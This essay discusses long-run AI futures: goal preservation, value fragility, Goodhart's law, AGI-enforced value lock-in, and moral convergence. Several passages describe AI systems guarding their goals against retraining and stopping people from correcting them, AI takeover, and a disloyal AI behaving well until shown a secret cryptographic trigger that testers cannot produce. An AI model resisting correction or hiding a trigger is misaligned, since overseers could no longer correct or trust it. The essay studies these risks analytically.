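A system that plans ahead has a reason to keep whatever goals it has. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions, the rankings of outcomes that guide their choices. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. That change would be a disaster by the agent's current standards, so the agent has reason to guard against it. Bostrom calls this aim "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, because a sensible agent revises its intermediate goals when it learns something relevant.

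An agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. Storing a complicated goal may take more resources than the goal is worth, or the agent may have a goal about which goals it has. It might also adopt a new goal to make a threat or promise believable. For example, if it visibly acquires a desire to punish attackers whatever the consequences, others have reason not to attack. Bostrom points out that agents able to change their goals openly could use this to enforce deals. An agent that has to live among equals might therefore bargain away, at least in part, a goal it acquired by accident.

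Omohundro describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so developers might be able to build a system that accepts correction. The argument also applies less clearly to Soares's tangle of drives, which has no single goal to protect. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to work out what their goals are before they make large changes to themselves. Until then, developers may be able to retrain them.

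People can delete a system that has strange goals but no power, so the accident becomes permanent only if the system, or a group of systems with similar goals, can stop others from correcting it. The system or group could then spread its goals much as the majority colour spreads in Pólya's urn. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects most future beings to be AI systems with designed preferences, and a dominant system would design those preferences.

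### Why a small error might cost nearly everything

An accidental goal could determine the future without ruining it. MacAskill observes that AI systems that took over would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, so anyone who considers a takeover bad for the long run must think this civilisation would be worse than a human one. Yudkowsky thinks it would be almost worthless even if its values were close to ours.

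Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) supports this with three imagined minds. One has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, and replays a single perfect experience forever. Another wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. A third makes genuine discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one small change would be this bad, not that every one would.

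He and Soares restate the point in the online supplement to their book. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* (2025), they argue that an AI making as many tiny titanium cubes as it can would not get bored, because boredom and fun are products of human biology and ancestry. In *Losing the Future* (2025), they add that even AIs that came to value happiness could neglect the many other things people care about.

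A future's worth depends on how the parts of value combine. If it is the product of the future's scores for novelty, consciousness and contact with reality, each between 0 and 1, then scores of 1, 1 and 0 make the future worth nothing. If it is the average, the same future keeps two-thirds of the maximum. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because value in them seems to multiply, but each example removes a value completely. A future that scores 0.9 on all three factors would still be worth 0.73. With twenty such factors it would be worth only 0.12, so many small errors can also lose most of the value.

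Adding a foreign goal may do less harm than leaving out a human one. *On the fragility of values* argues that an AI that maximises human values plus something else could still produce a good world. Suppose the value the AI gets from each goal grows with the square root of the resources it spends on it. If it weights the two goals equally, it splits its resources evenly, and human values reach 71% of their maximum. If it gives the other goal ten times the weight, it still spends about 1% of its resources on human values, which reach 10% of their maximum. But if returns do not diminish, the AI spends nothing on human values even when the other goal has only slightly more weight.

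### Choosing by a flawed measure

Carlsmith says that the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest version treats an AI's goal as an imperfect measure of what people value:

proxy = true value + error

Let both parts follow independent normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and equal variance. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) works through this case. When the proxy is 4, the expected true value is 2 and the expected error is also 2. In general, the true part is the proxy multiplied by

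variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Half the gain in the proxy is therefore a gain in true value, however strong the selection. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the proportion falls to a tenth. Selection is then very inefficient, but stronger selection still produces more true value.

The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. In this example, the true value is still normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². The table gives the average true value of the options with the highest proxy scores.

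| Options kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

Mild selection works about equally well with normal and heavy-tailed error. Strong selection works even better with normal error, but with heavy-tailed error it loses nearly everything that mild selection gained. The chance that an option's true value is above 10 is less than one in 10²³, while the chance that a heavy-tailed error is above 10 is one in 100. Almost every option with a proxy score above 10 therefore has a large error and an ordinary true value.

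Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to that of a random choice as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

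They also tested two reward models, programs that score an AI's answers during training. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is mildly reassuring about current methods. But the proofs about selection assume independence, which probably does not hold in practice, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

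If a proxy's error is not independent of the true value, selecting for the proxy can lower the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if extreme errors are more likely when the true value is low, pushing the proxy up can drive the true value down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the true value is lowest where the proxy is highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for errors with very heavy tails. Under this rule, keeping less than the top 14% by proxy can be counterproductive even if the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

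In most of these results, failure means doing no better than a random choice. That is much worse for a system that rearranges galaxies than for a chatbot. A chatbot's random answer might be an ordinary one, but nearly all arrangements of matter contain nothing that anyone values. The mathematics does not show that an AI would make heavy-tailed errors or push its goal to an extreme. Stopping at the top 20% in the table would avoid the losses from heavy-tailed errors, but if the errors were normally distributed, it would give up much of the gain from harder selection.

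### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call an AI's goals arbitrary may mean that the goals are random, so that training the same system again with different random starting settings would produce different ones. Or they may mean that the goals are systematic but have little to do with what people care about, so that every training run would go wrong in the same way.

The outcome is a matter of chance only if the goals vary randomly from run to run. If every run leads to the same unwanted goals, the process has a single attractor, and the outcome is predictable in principle and might be correctable. If a gun always shoots five centimetres to the left, its owner can aim five centimetres to the right, but no such adjustment helps if the shots scatter randomly.

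Yudkowsky and Soares often argue from unpredictability, which fits either meaning. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson's review of their book, quotes their claim that an AI's mature preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". They compare this with human evolution, which produced a liking for sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. An observer of early humans might well have failed to foresee that, but the taste for sweetness is systematic, since nearly all people share it. Anyone who had watched one human population discover sucralose could have predicted that the next would like it too.

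The difference also affects whether several attempts are safer than one. Suppose ten companies each have a 50% chance of producing a system with bad goals. The chance that all ten systems are bad is about one in a thousand if the errors are random and independent, but 50% if they come from a shared flaw in the training method. However, independent errors help only if people can tell which systems are good, and any test of a system's goals is another imperfect proxy.

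Developers could find out whether errors in a system's goals are random or systematic by training many small systems from different random starting points and comparing how they act in unfamiliar situations. If the systems go wrong in the same way, developers can change the training and try again. This works only if small systems resemble large ones closely enough and nobody has yet built a system that can refuse correction. Once such a system is in control, the kind of error no longer matters.

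### Values learned from people

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. Language models give some reason to doubt this. They learn concepts such as fairness and kindness from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can then draw on those concepts when training them to be helpful. Bostrom allowed that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. A system that has learned from human text resembles a human mind much less closely than such a copy would, but its goals need not be a random draw from all possible goals.

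A system can understand a value without holding it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and ambition, so a model that can imitate everyone does not necessarily adopt the values of the kindest people. The reply is therefore a reason to think extreme cases such as paperclips are less likely, but it does not show that a system's values will be close enough. Experiments can test how well trained values hold up, but good behaviour in familiar settings is not enough to answer the fragility argument.

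Hanson objects instead that the argument proves too much. If we can infer almost nothing about what a mind will want later from its training and selection, the same should be true of human descendants, whose values culture will also change unpredictably. People would then have to prevent nearly all change. Hanson also doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and thinks people may have a long time to respond to how AIs behave.

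One reply under the review compares values to the design of an engine, which random changes will ruin but informed, well-intentioned changes may not. This answers the claim that all change is equally dangerous, but it does not show that human cultural change has been mostly deliberate. Hanson's own worry about cultural drift suggests that much of it has not been.

### Are people's values fragile relative to one another?

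In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith extends the objection to differences between people. The formal argument for fragility sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ, so it should apply to two people as well as to a person and an AI. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside an experience machine. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, their ideal futures are nearly worthless.

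Everyday agreement can hide such differences. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral views to train lines that share a route through a city and then separate. A utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity, but their ideal universes may have almost nothing in common. Two utilitarians can differ just as much if one wants as much happiness as possible and the other cares only about removing suffering, and so might prefer an empty universe.

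If people would come to agree after enough reflection, these differences might not matter. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that so far lacks a defence. Without this hypothesis, the argument implies, absurdly, that each person should fear a future controlled by anyone else, and perhaps even by their own later self, whose values might have changed slightly after reading a book.

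Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips, and that the argument's assumptions can be questioned. But whatever protects people from small differences in one another's values might also protect them from small differences in an AI's. For instance, if people reach a point where more resources add little to what they value, they lose little by leaving room for others. Developers might be able to build AIs whose values level off in the same way.

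If nothing of this kind protects people from one another, aligning AI with its operators would only replace the accidents of training with the accidents that put one company, government or person in control. Both dangers are greatest when a single agent can push its values to the limit everywhere. Carlsmith is wary of judging either people or AIs mainly by what they would do with that much power.

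## The view that early choices can set the long-run course

People could also give an AI system lasting goals on purpose. If capable systems protect their goals, whoever succeeds in choosing those goals might fix part of the future for as long as civilisation lasts. Finnveden and colleagues, following Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), argue that AGI would make it feasible to lock in very different goals, such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion. The case for early steering also depends on how likely people are to try, and whether anyone can tell in advance which choices would make the future better.

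### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

MacAskill describes a simple version. Suppose that one country, company or alliance becomes dominant soon after AGI arrives and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could take four steps:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
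3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload an original copy from time to time, to check whether the working AGIs still have their original goals after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

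A stored mind can settle questions that a text leaves open. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and a citizen then makes a thousand digital copies of herself. The text doesn't cover this case, and its writers may be long dead. But an AGI that had spent years discussing hard cases with them could probably give an answer close to the one they would have given. Finnveden and colleagues contrast this with the Bible, whose writers recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about new technologies.

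Nobody can yet do the first step reliably, but it requires less than a full solution to alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so the founders would not have to control a superintelligence. A dominant power could also ban competing systems, which would let it use methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. And Finnveden and colleagues think the AGI's values would only need to be similar to the founders', because the alternative might be to rely on many generations of successors. If small errors in values can destroy nearly everything worth having, as Yudkowsky argues, settling for similar values is risky when the AGI shapes the whole future. Similar values are more plausibly enough for a narrow goal, such as preventing the use of certain weapons.

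The second step would remove a weakness of past regimes, whose soldiers and officials could change sides. The rest of the population could still rebel, but watching them would be cheap. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, so a human-level AI watching one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After two more decades at those rates, the cost would be about $2,400 a year at the slow end and about a dollar at the fast end. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could still let them change its policies by voting.

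A single country could do the same within its borders, as long as it kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind each other with a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

### Protecting the stored copies

Computers occasionally corrupt the data they store. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability

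3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, that is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong at once, so the probability falls to about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies reduces it by a factor of roughly 30.

The computer also has to repair the copies regularly, or errors will build up until the vote is worthless. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, and every night the computer resets all five copies to the majority value. A petabyte of data then has only about a 0.003% chance of containing a single wrong bit after a billion years. The same method works for calculations. Several machines carry out each part, and the most common result becomes the input for the next part. The number of machines needed for each part grows with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles it.

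All this assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is a 0.1% chance that one event will corrupt every copy, adding copies cannot bring the risk below 0.1%. Storing them far apart protects against fires and earthquakes, but not against a flaw they all share.

### Why an exact copy can still change its mind

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it doesn't stop a program designed to learn from changing as it runs. Suppose five copies of an AGI read a persuasive but unsound argument that citizens with many digital copies deserve no vote. All five process the argument without hardware errors and accept it. Their majority vote is unanimous, so error correction doesn't detect that they now interpret the constitution differently than before.

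Human values seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences can shift them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that AGIs will be any different. Even if an AGI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, storing that file might not be enough to preserve them, because most goals depend on other concepts. If the AGI's understanding of "citizen" changes, so does its goal of protecting citizens.

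Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies, most of which limit the power of systems that have learned a lot. An AI with a routine job can be reset to a well-tested state every day. An AI doing research needs weeks of context, so it cannot be reset daily, but copies that know less about the project can approve each new design. If drift is random, several systems with slightly different histories can vote independently on a decision.

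For an important decision, the institution could load many original copies and give each the facts and arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the merits is influencing them. Less informed copies could also read a summary of a more informed copy's reasoning and raise the alarm if that reasoning breaks a rule they never wanted broken.

Tests can also help, such as simulating a crisis to see how an AI behaves. But a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that testers can't produce. For example, it could behave well until someone shows it the two very large prime numbers whose product is a particular number. The AI could easily check them by multiplying, but testers would find it extremely hard to work them out from the product. They would then have to look for the disloyal intention inside the system, and it is uncertain how well they will be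 able to read the workings of future AIs.

As a last resort, the institution could avoid whatever causes trouble by training simple AIs to recognise and block dangerous arguments, forbidding philosophy, or even halting technological progress. A society that did all of this might last for millions of years on Earth, but might never develop the means to leave before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

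These remedies are fairly convincing against random drift. They are less convincing against systematic change, because the original copies share any blind spots and because someone has to decide what counts as drift. For example, a mind saved in 1787 and reloaded later might well have classed support for women's suffrage as drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting and testing minds in this way could also be seriously wrong if the AIs are conscious.

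They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting outside disruption solid, and those about aligning AGI and preventing drift less certain. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. For a trillion years, they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that stability is feasible, and their own best guess is above 50%.

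### Long lives, designed successors and edited minds

Choices could also last because the people who made them stay alive and in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might never end without outside interference.

The historical evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Presumably rivals remove most dictators before they die of old age. A longer life would therefore extend a dictator's rule much more if the army could not rebel.

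Values can also outlive their holders if each generation designs the next, by building AIs or choosing its children's preferences. MacAskill points out that a dictatorship would then need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. A free society could also lock in its values without meaning to. A saying paraphrased from the physicist Max Planck holds that science advances one funeral at a time, as people with new ideas replace their elders. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designed its children to share its current morals could end that progress.

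People may also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could remove their capacity for doubt, and a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable to prove their commitment. Even a modest edit, such as a new desire to obey a certain teacher, could last if the person also added a desire to keep it.

In a footnote, MacAskill adds that the result may depend heavily on how people resolve inconsistencies in their preferences. For example, suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they give up the first preference, B ranks highest. If they give up the second, C does, and if they give up the third, A does. A passing mood could determine which preference they give up, and the choice would then last for as long as the person exists.

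Technological maturity would make all of these arrangements more durable, since no new invention could upset them. A comment under MacAskill's short summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better…*, reduces the argument to two premises: changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions, and those changes will slow greatly after a period of explosive growth. If so, values and institutions should also change more slowly.

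The argument is plausible, but it supports more than one view, because technological maturity would preserve whatever was in place when it arrived, whether or not people had chosen it. Assadi also relies on maturity to explain how the winners of competition could stay dominant.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could secure power indefinitely in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next twenty years, then the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extends life expectancy faster than they age.

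Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of keeping power forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

If the risk stays at 10% per period, the rulers' chance of keeping power for n periods is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% after ten periods and about 0.5% after fifty. They would be certain to lose power eventually.

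Longer periods alone are not enough to keep rulers in power forever. Suppose the first period lasts ten years and each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, but every period carries a 10% risk that the rulers lose power. They will still lose it eventually, though it may take a very long time. They have a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, and a 2% chance of surviving 37 periods, or about 1.4 trillion years.

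The general condition, which MacAskill also gives in a footnote, uses the hazard rate h(t), the chance per unit of time of losing power at time t for rulers who still have it. The probability of keeping power until time T is

exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Power can last forever only if the risk of losing it in each period adds up to a finite total over all time. A risk that falls in proportion to 1/t² meets this condition, but one that falls in proportion to 1/t falls too slowly. Permanence is also impossible if the risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, for example because of alien civilisations or a mistake that nobody can foresee.

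Most of the danger to the rulers comes early. In the example where the risk halves, opponents who have failed for three periods have only about a 2.5% chance of ever succeeding. A group could also pass the point of no return before AGI arrives, if it can hold power until then. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have done something similar. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds those values into AGI-enforced institutions, choices made in the eighteenth century could shape the very long run.

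The halving is an assumption, however. The risk to rulers falls only if their means of keeping power improve faster than their challengers' means of taking it. An army of loyal AIs would be a large improvement, but the advantage could disappear if rivals have such armies too.

### Would anyone try?

Finnveden and colleagues discuss likelihood only briefly. Their most interesting argument is that leaders may need great stability just to survive. If AGI speeds up technology and politics, a person could live through many wars and shifts of power in a few years. Leaders who want to keep their position, or just live out their natural lives, might therefore build strong institutions for verifying AIs and enforcing agreements. Once those institutions existed, making them last far longer might take little extra effort.

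Growing wealth would also make stability more affordable, and rivals who distrust each other could jointly build AIs to enforce a compromise. MacAskill adds that declining to lock in one's values can seem reckless, whether to a democrat who fears a future fascist takeover or a fascist who fears democracy. However, Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't change if they changed their minds.

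MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. The expected variance falls by a third if this century has a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged. It also falls by a third if events this century are certain to move the chance of a future worth 100 from 50% to either about 79% or about 21%.

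The figure is MacAskill's judgement, based on several claims rather than a calculation. In August 2025, the forecast on the site Metaculus was a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, using one definition of AGI. MacAskill thinks explosive technological and industrial growth would more likely than not follow. In the short summary, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. He expects such an explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. He also expects people in power to try to keep it, as they often have, and thinks longer lives would give them more reason to.

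As a rough calculation, suppose complete settlement is the only way to reduce the variance, and that it requires both AGI and explosive growth. If the chance of AGI this century is 90% and the chance of explosive growth after it is 60%, then the chance of settlement given both must be about 62% to reduce the variance by a third. Partial effects would make a reduction of a third easier to reach, but it is still a bold estimate, and someone who doubts that power will concentrate could reasonably choose a much lower one.

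### From blind forces to deliberate steering

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas place the idea in a longer history in *The Choice Transition* (2024), an essay on the blog Strange Cities. Physics explains most of what happened ten billion years ago, biological evolution much of what happened before humans, and culture much of what followed. Each gave rise to the next without foresight. People now have some foresight, but not enough to control the outcome. For example, nobody in the 1870s was aiming for a world with nuclear weapons and climate change.

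Deliberate steering could be different, because people or AIs who understood what might displace them could prevent it, or allow only the changes they endorsed. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas therefore think that once deliberate steering becomes the dominant influence, it is unlikely ever to lose that position. This would not require a single ruler, since a liberal democracy could do the steering if its voters were well informed enough to foresee dangerous developments and could agree on how to respond.

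AI could bring this about sooner by improving foresight and coordination, or by concentrating power. AI systems might also do the steering themselves, with or without human consent. But AI could also intensify competition enough to make it harder for anyone to steer.

According to the essay, people steering early might choose only how later changes happen, not a final state. But its claim of permanence has the same weakness as escape velocity, because those in control would have to foresee every development that could displace them, and a single failure could end their control.

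### Does the order of arrival matter?

In *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, Williams (2025) argues that the long-run course depends on whether AGI or decentralised collective intelligence (networks that reason together without a central controller) comes first. He expects intelligence to settle into centralised control and competition for resources if AGI comes first, and into lasting cooperation if collective intelligence does. Because he thinks whichever takes hold first becomes practically irreversible, he recommends delaying AGI and speeding up the development of collective intelligence.

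Williams's mathematics does not establish this. He starts from a general equation, dS/dt = f(S, λ), in which S is the degree of centralisation and λ stands for outside constraints such as regulation. He asserts that f has thresholds beyond which each state becomes self-sustaining, but never specifies f. If f were S − S³, there would be two basins, as in the example with attractors at −1 and +1, but if it were 1 − S, there would be only one, and the order of arrival would not affect the long-run outcome.

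The second model is more specific. If x is the share of agents that cooperate, and P_C and P_D are the payoffs to cooperating and competing, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

With constant payoffs, the sign of the right-hand side does not depend on x. Whichever of cooperation and competition has the higher payoff takes over from any mixed starting point, whether its initial share is 1% or 99%. This is the view that selection decides the outcome, regardless of which side came first. To produce two basins, cooperation has to become more rewarding as it becomes more common, as a language or a technical standard does. Williams says that early dominance locks in the incentive to compete, but the model contains no rule that would make this happen.

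In the third model, each newcomer joins one of two networks, and the probability of joining a network equals that network's share of all connections. If each newcomer adds one connection, the model is Pólya's urn, in which early luck has lasting effects but there is no threshold beyond which one network takes over completely.

Williams therefore assumes irreversibility instead of deriving it, and leaves simulations and historical case studies for future research. His assumption is also weaker than "irreversibility" suggests, because he allows that a large enough outside push could reverse the outcome. The order in which systems arrive could still matter, for instance if the first ones shape laws and technical standards that later ones have to follow. But AGI would not necessarily lead to centralisation, since several rival companies could build it at about the same time, and people could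 use it to run a decentralised network.

### Knowing which way to push

An early choice can have permanent effects without anyone being able to tell whether they will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, accepts that MacAskill has argued well for contingent and lasting effects, but doesn't accept that he has shown them to be predictably good or bad. Immortality, for example, might entrench old prejudices or give people time to learn from their mistakes. A treaty on space made now might prevent a grab for resources or get in the way of a better treaty written later with the help of superintelligent advisers.

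The objection is correct about the variance estimate. A fall in variance means that events this century will matter, but it does not mean that anyone knows how to improve them. If a choice is irreversible and nobody knows where either option leads, it matters a great deal, but careful thought does not help in making it.

It is less convincing for some specific cases, such as a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They also face less pressure to justify their views to opponents. These are reasons to expect a permanent dictatorship to be worse than most alternatives, even if we cannot predict much else about it.

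MacAskill also argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on similar judgements. If humans died out, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation, provided that most other mammals survived. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, human extinction would leave the region empty in only a quarter of cases. Reducing the risk of extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and its value would depend partly on whether humans would do better than their replacements. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility that less drastic improvements to civilisation's course are worth more in expectation than reducing existential risk.

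People who are unsure which values are best may still have reason to want some things to last. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to secure basic human rights permanently, or to build institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary to prevent someone else from locking in worse values later. But protecting reflection for centuries is a good plan only if reflection tends to improve people's values. If reflection would eventually lead everyone to the same values, it matters much less who is in charge at the start.

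## The views that futures converge anyway or never settle

Choices made around an intelligence explosion would matter less to the long run if nearly every starting point led to the same values, because later generations would correct early mistakes. They would also matter less if history never settled, because later events would erase their effects.

### Could capable minds discover what is right?

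Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, capable minds might discover moral truths the way they discover theorems, and philosophers may have made slow progress only because human brains are poorly suited to the work. Even a world dictator might then ask superintelligent advisers what is worth having, come to want it, and produce an excellent future. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), but report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts held it.

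For this to work, most people with power have to reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. They have to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty only because they care about poverty won't switch causes when they learn that another one matters more.

There seems to be some evidence of convergence already. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Over the last few centuries, opinion in much of the world has also moved against slavery and towards democracy.

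MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people may agree on health and wealth because these are useful for almost any goal, and that this agreement may not last once everyone has plenty. Alexander's train lines similarly share a route through the city and separate outside it. Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

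They compare moral reflection so far to the first ten metres of a walk from a shared starting point. Two people whose directions differ by one degree are only 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly three kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, which is the point in dispute.

Past moral progress might be a sign of such a pull, but it has other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that industrialised first held them, or because they suit industrial economies. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect further progress once human labour has lost its economic value. Many past reforms also depended on victims who could protest and strike, but chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

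Even people who could discover moral truths might not act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily motivates a person to avoid it. If it does, people who suspect that morality is demanding have a reason not to learn the truth. If it doesn't, they may learn it and carry on as before, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the true morality, if there is one, to seem strange or even alien to most people, which would make both problems worse. But people may struggle to avoid the truth for long, because a few curious people could discover and publish it.

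### Would people want the same things on reflection?

Convergence doesn't require moral truths. Many anti-realists, who think there are none, still distinguish a person's current values from those they would hold after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Humans share a biology and much of their experience, so perhaps careful thought would lead them to want similar things.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would make people's views converge, because it leaves so many questions open. Two people who both come to believe that only pleasure matters still have to agree on which experiences are best and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are little help, since no human has had most of the possible experiences. The two people also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far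 to let their values move. If they had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each of 30 such questions, they would have only about a 21% chance of agreeing on all of them.

This is a serious problem only if small disagreements would greatly reduce the value of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume they would, because they think only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value that civilisation could achieve. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is similar. The same reply applies to both: near agreement may be good enough if extra resources eventually add little to what people value.

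Growing wealth might make people more generous, since they can satisfy their selfish wants first and spend the rest on others. The evidence so far is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit. For example, a person might want to collect ever more galaxies.

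If shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target, any strong convergence would have to come from something else, such as much better arguments for one moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this would probably lead AIs and aliens to converge too. They therefore think it more likely that nearly everyone converges, or nearly no one does, than that humans converge only with one another. If convergence were that broad, the values of the first dominant AI systems would matter much less.

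### Trade between moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, the minority could have every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wants. This could work even if only one person in a million held the correct moral view and wanted to act on it.

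Trade works less well when each side always wants more resources and uses them differently. If one group wants pleasure and another wants wisdom, they might build a society of happy, wise people that nearly satisfies both. But two groups that worship different gods cannot build one temple that suits both, even though their values look more alike than those of the first two groups.

Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If a unit of resources spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would cancel all the good the other 99% could do.

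MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

A second kind of trade works better when wants are unlimited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose a galaxy of copies is worth 1,000 to its owner, and a flourishing galaxy is worth 1 to each of the million people. Each person then gets 1,000 if everyone makes copies, but 1,000,000 if everyone chooses flourishing.

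But a person who makes copies while the others keep the deal gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, so everyone has a reason to cheat. The deal also fails with fewer than 1,000 owners, because making copies is then better for everyone. A dictator who owned all the galaxies would fill every one with copies. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for.

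Voluntary contracts seem less promising. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal blocks it. If 90% is enough, each person may hope to be among the 10% who don't sign. With advanced technology, people might even edit their minds to stop caring about the shared good, and nobody would then ask them to pay for it.

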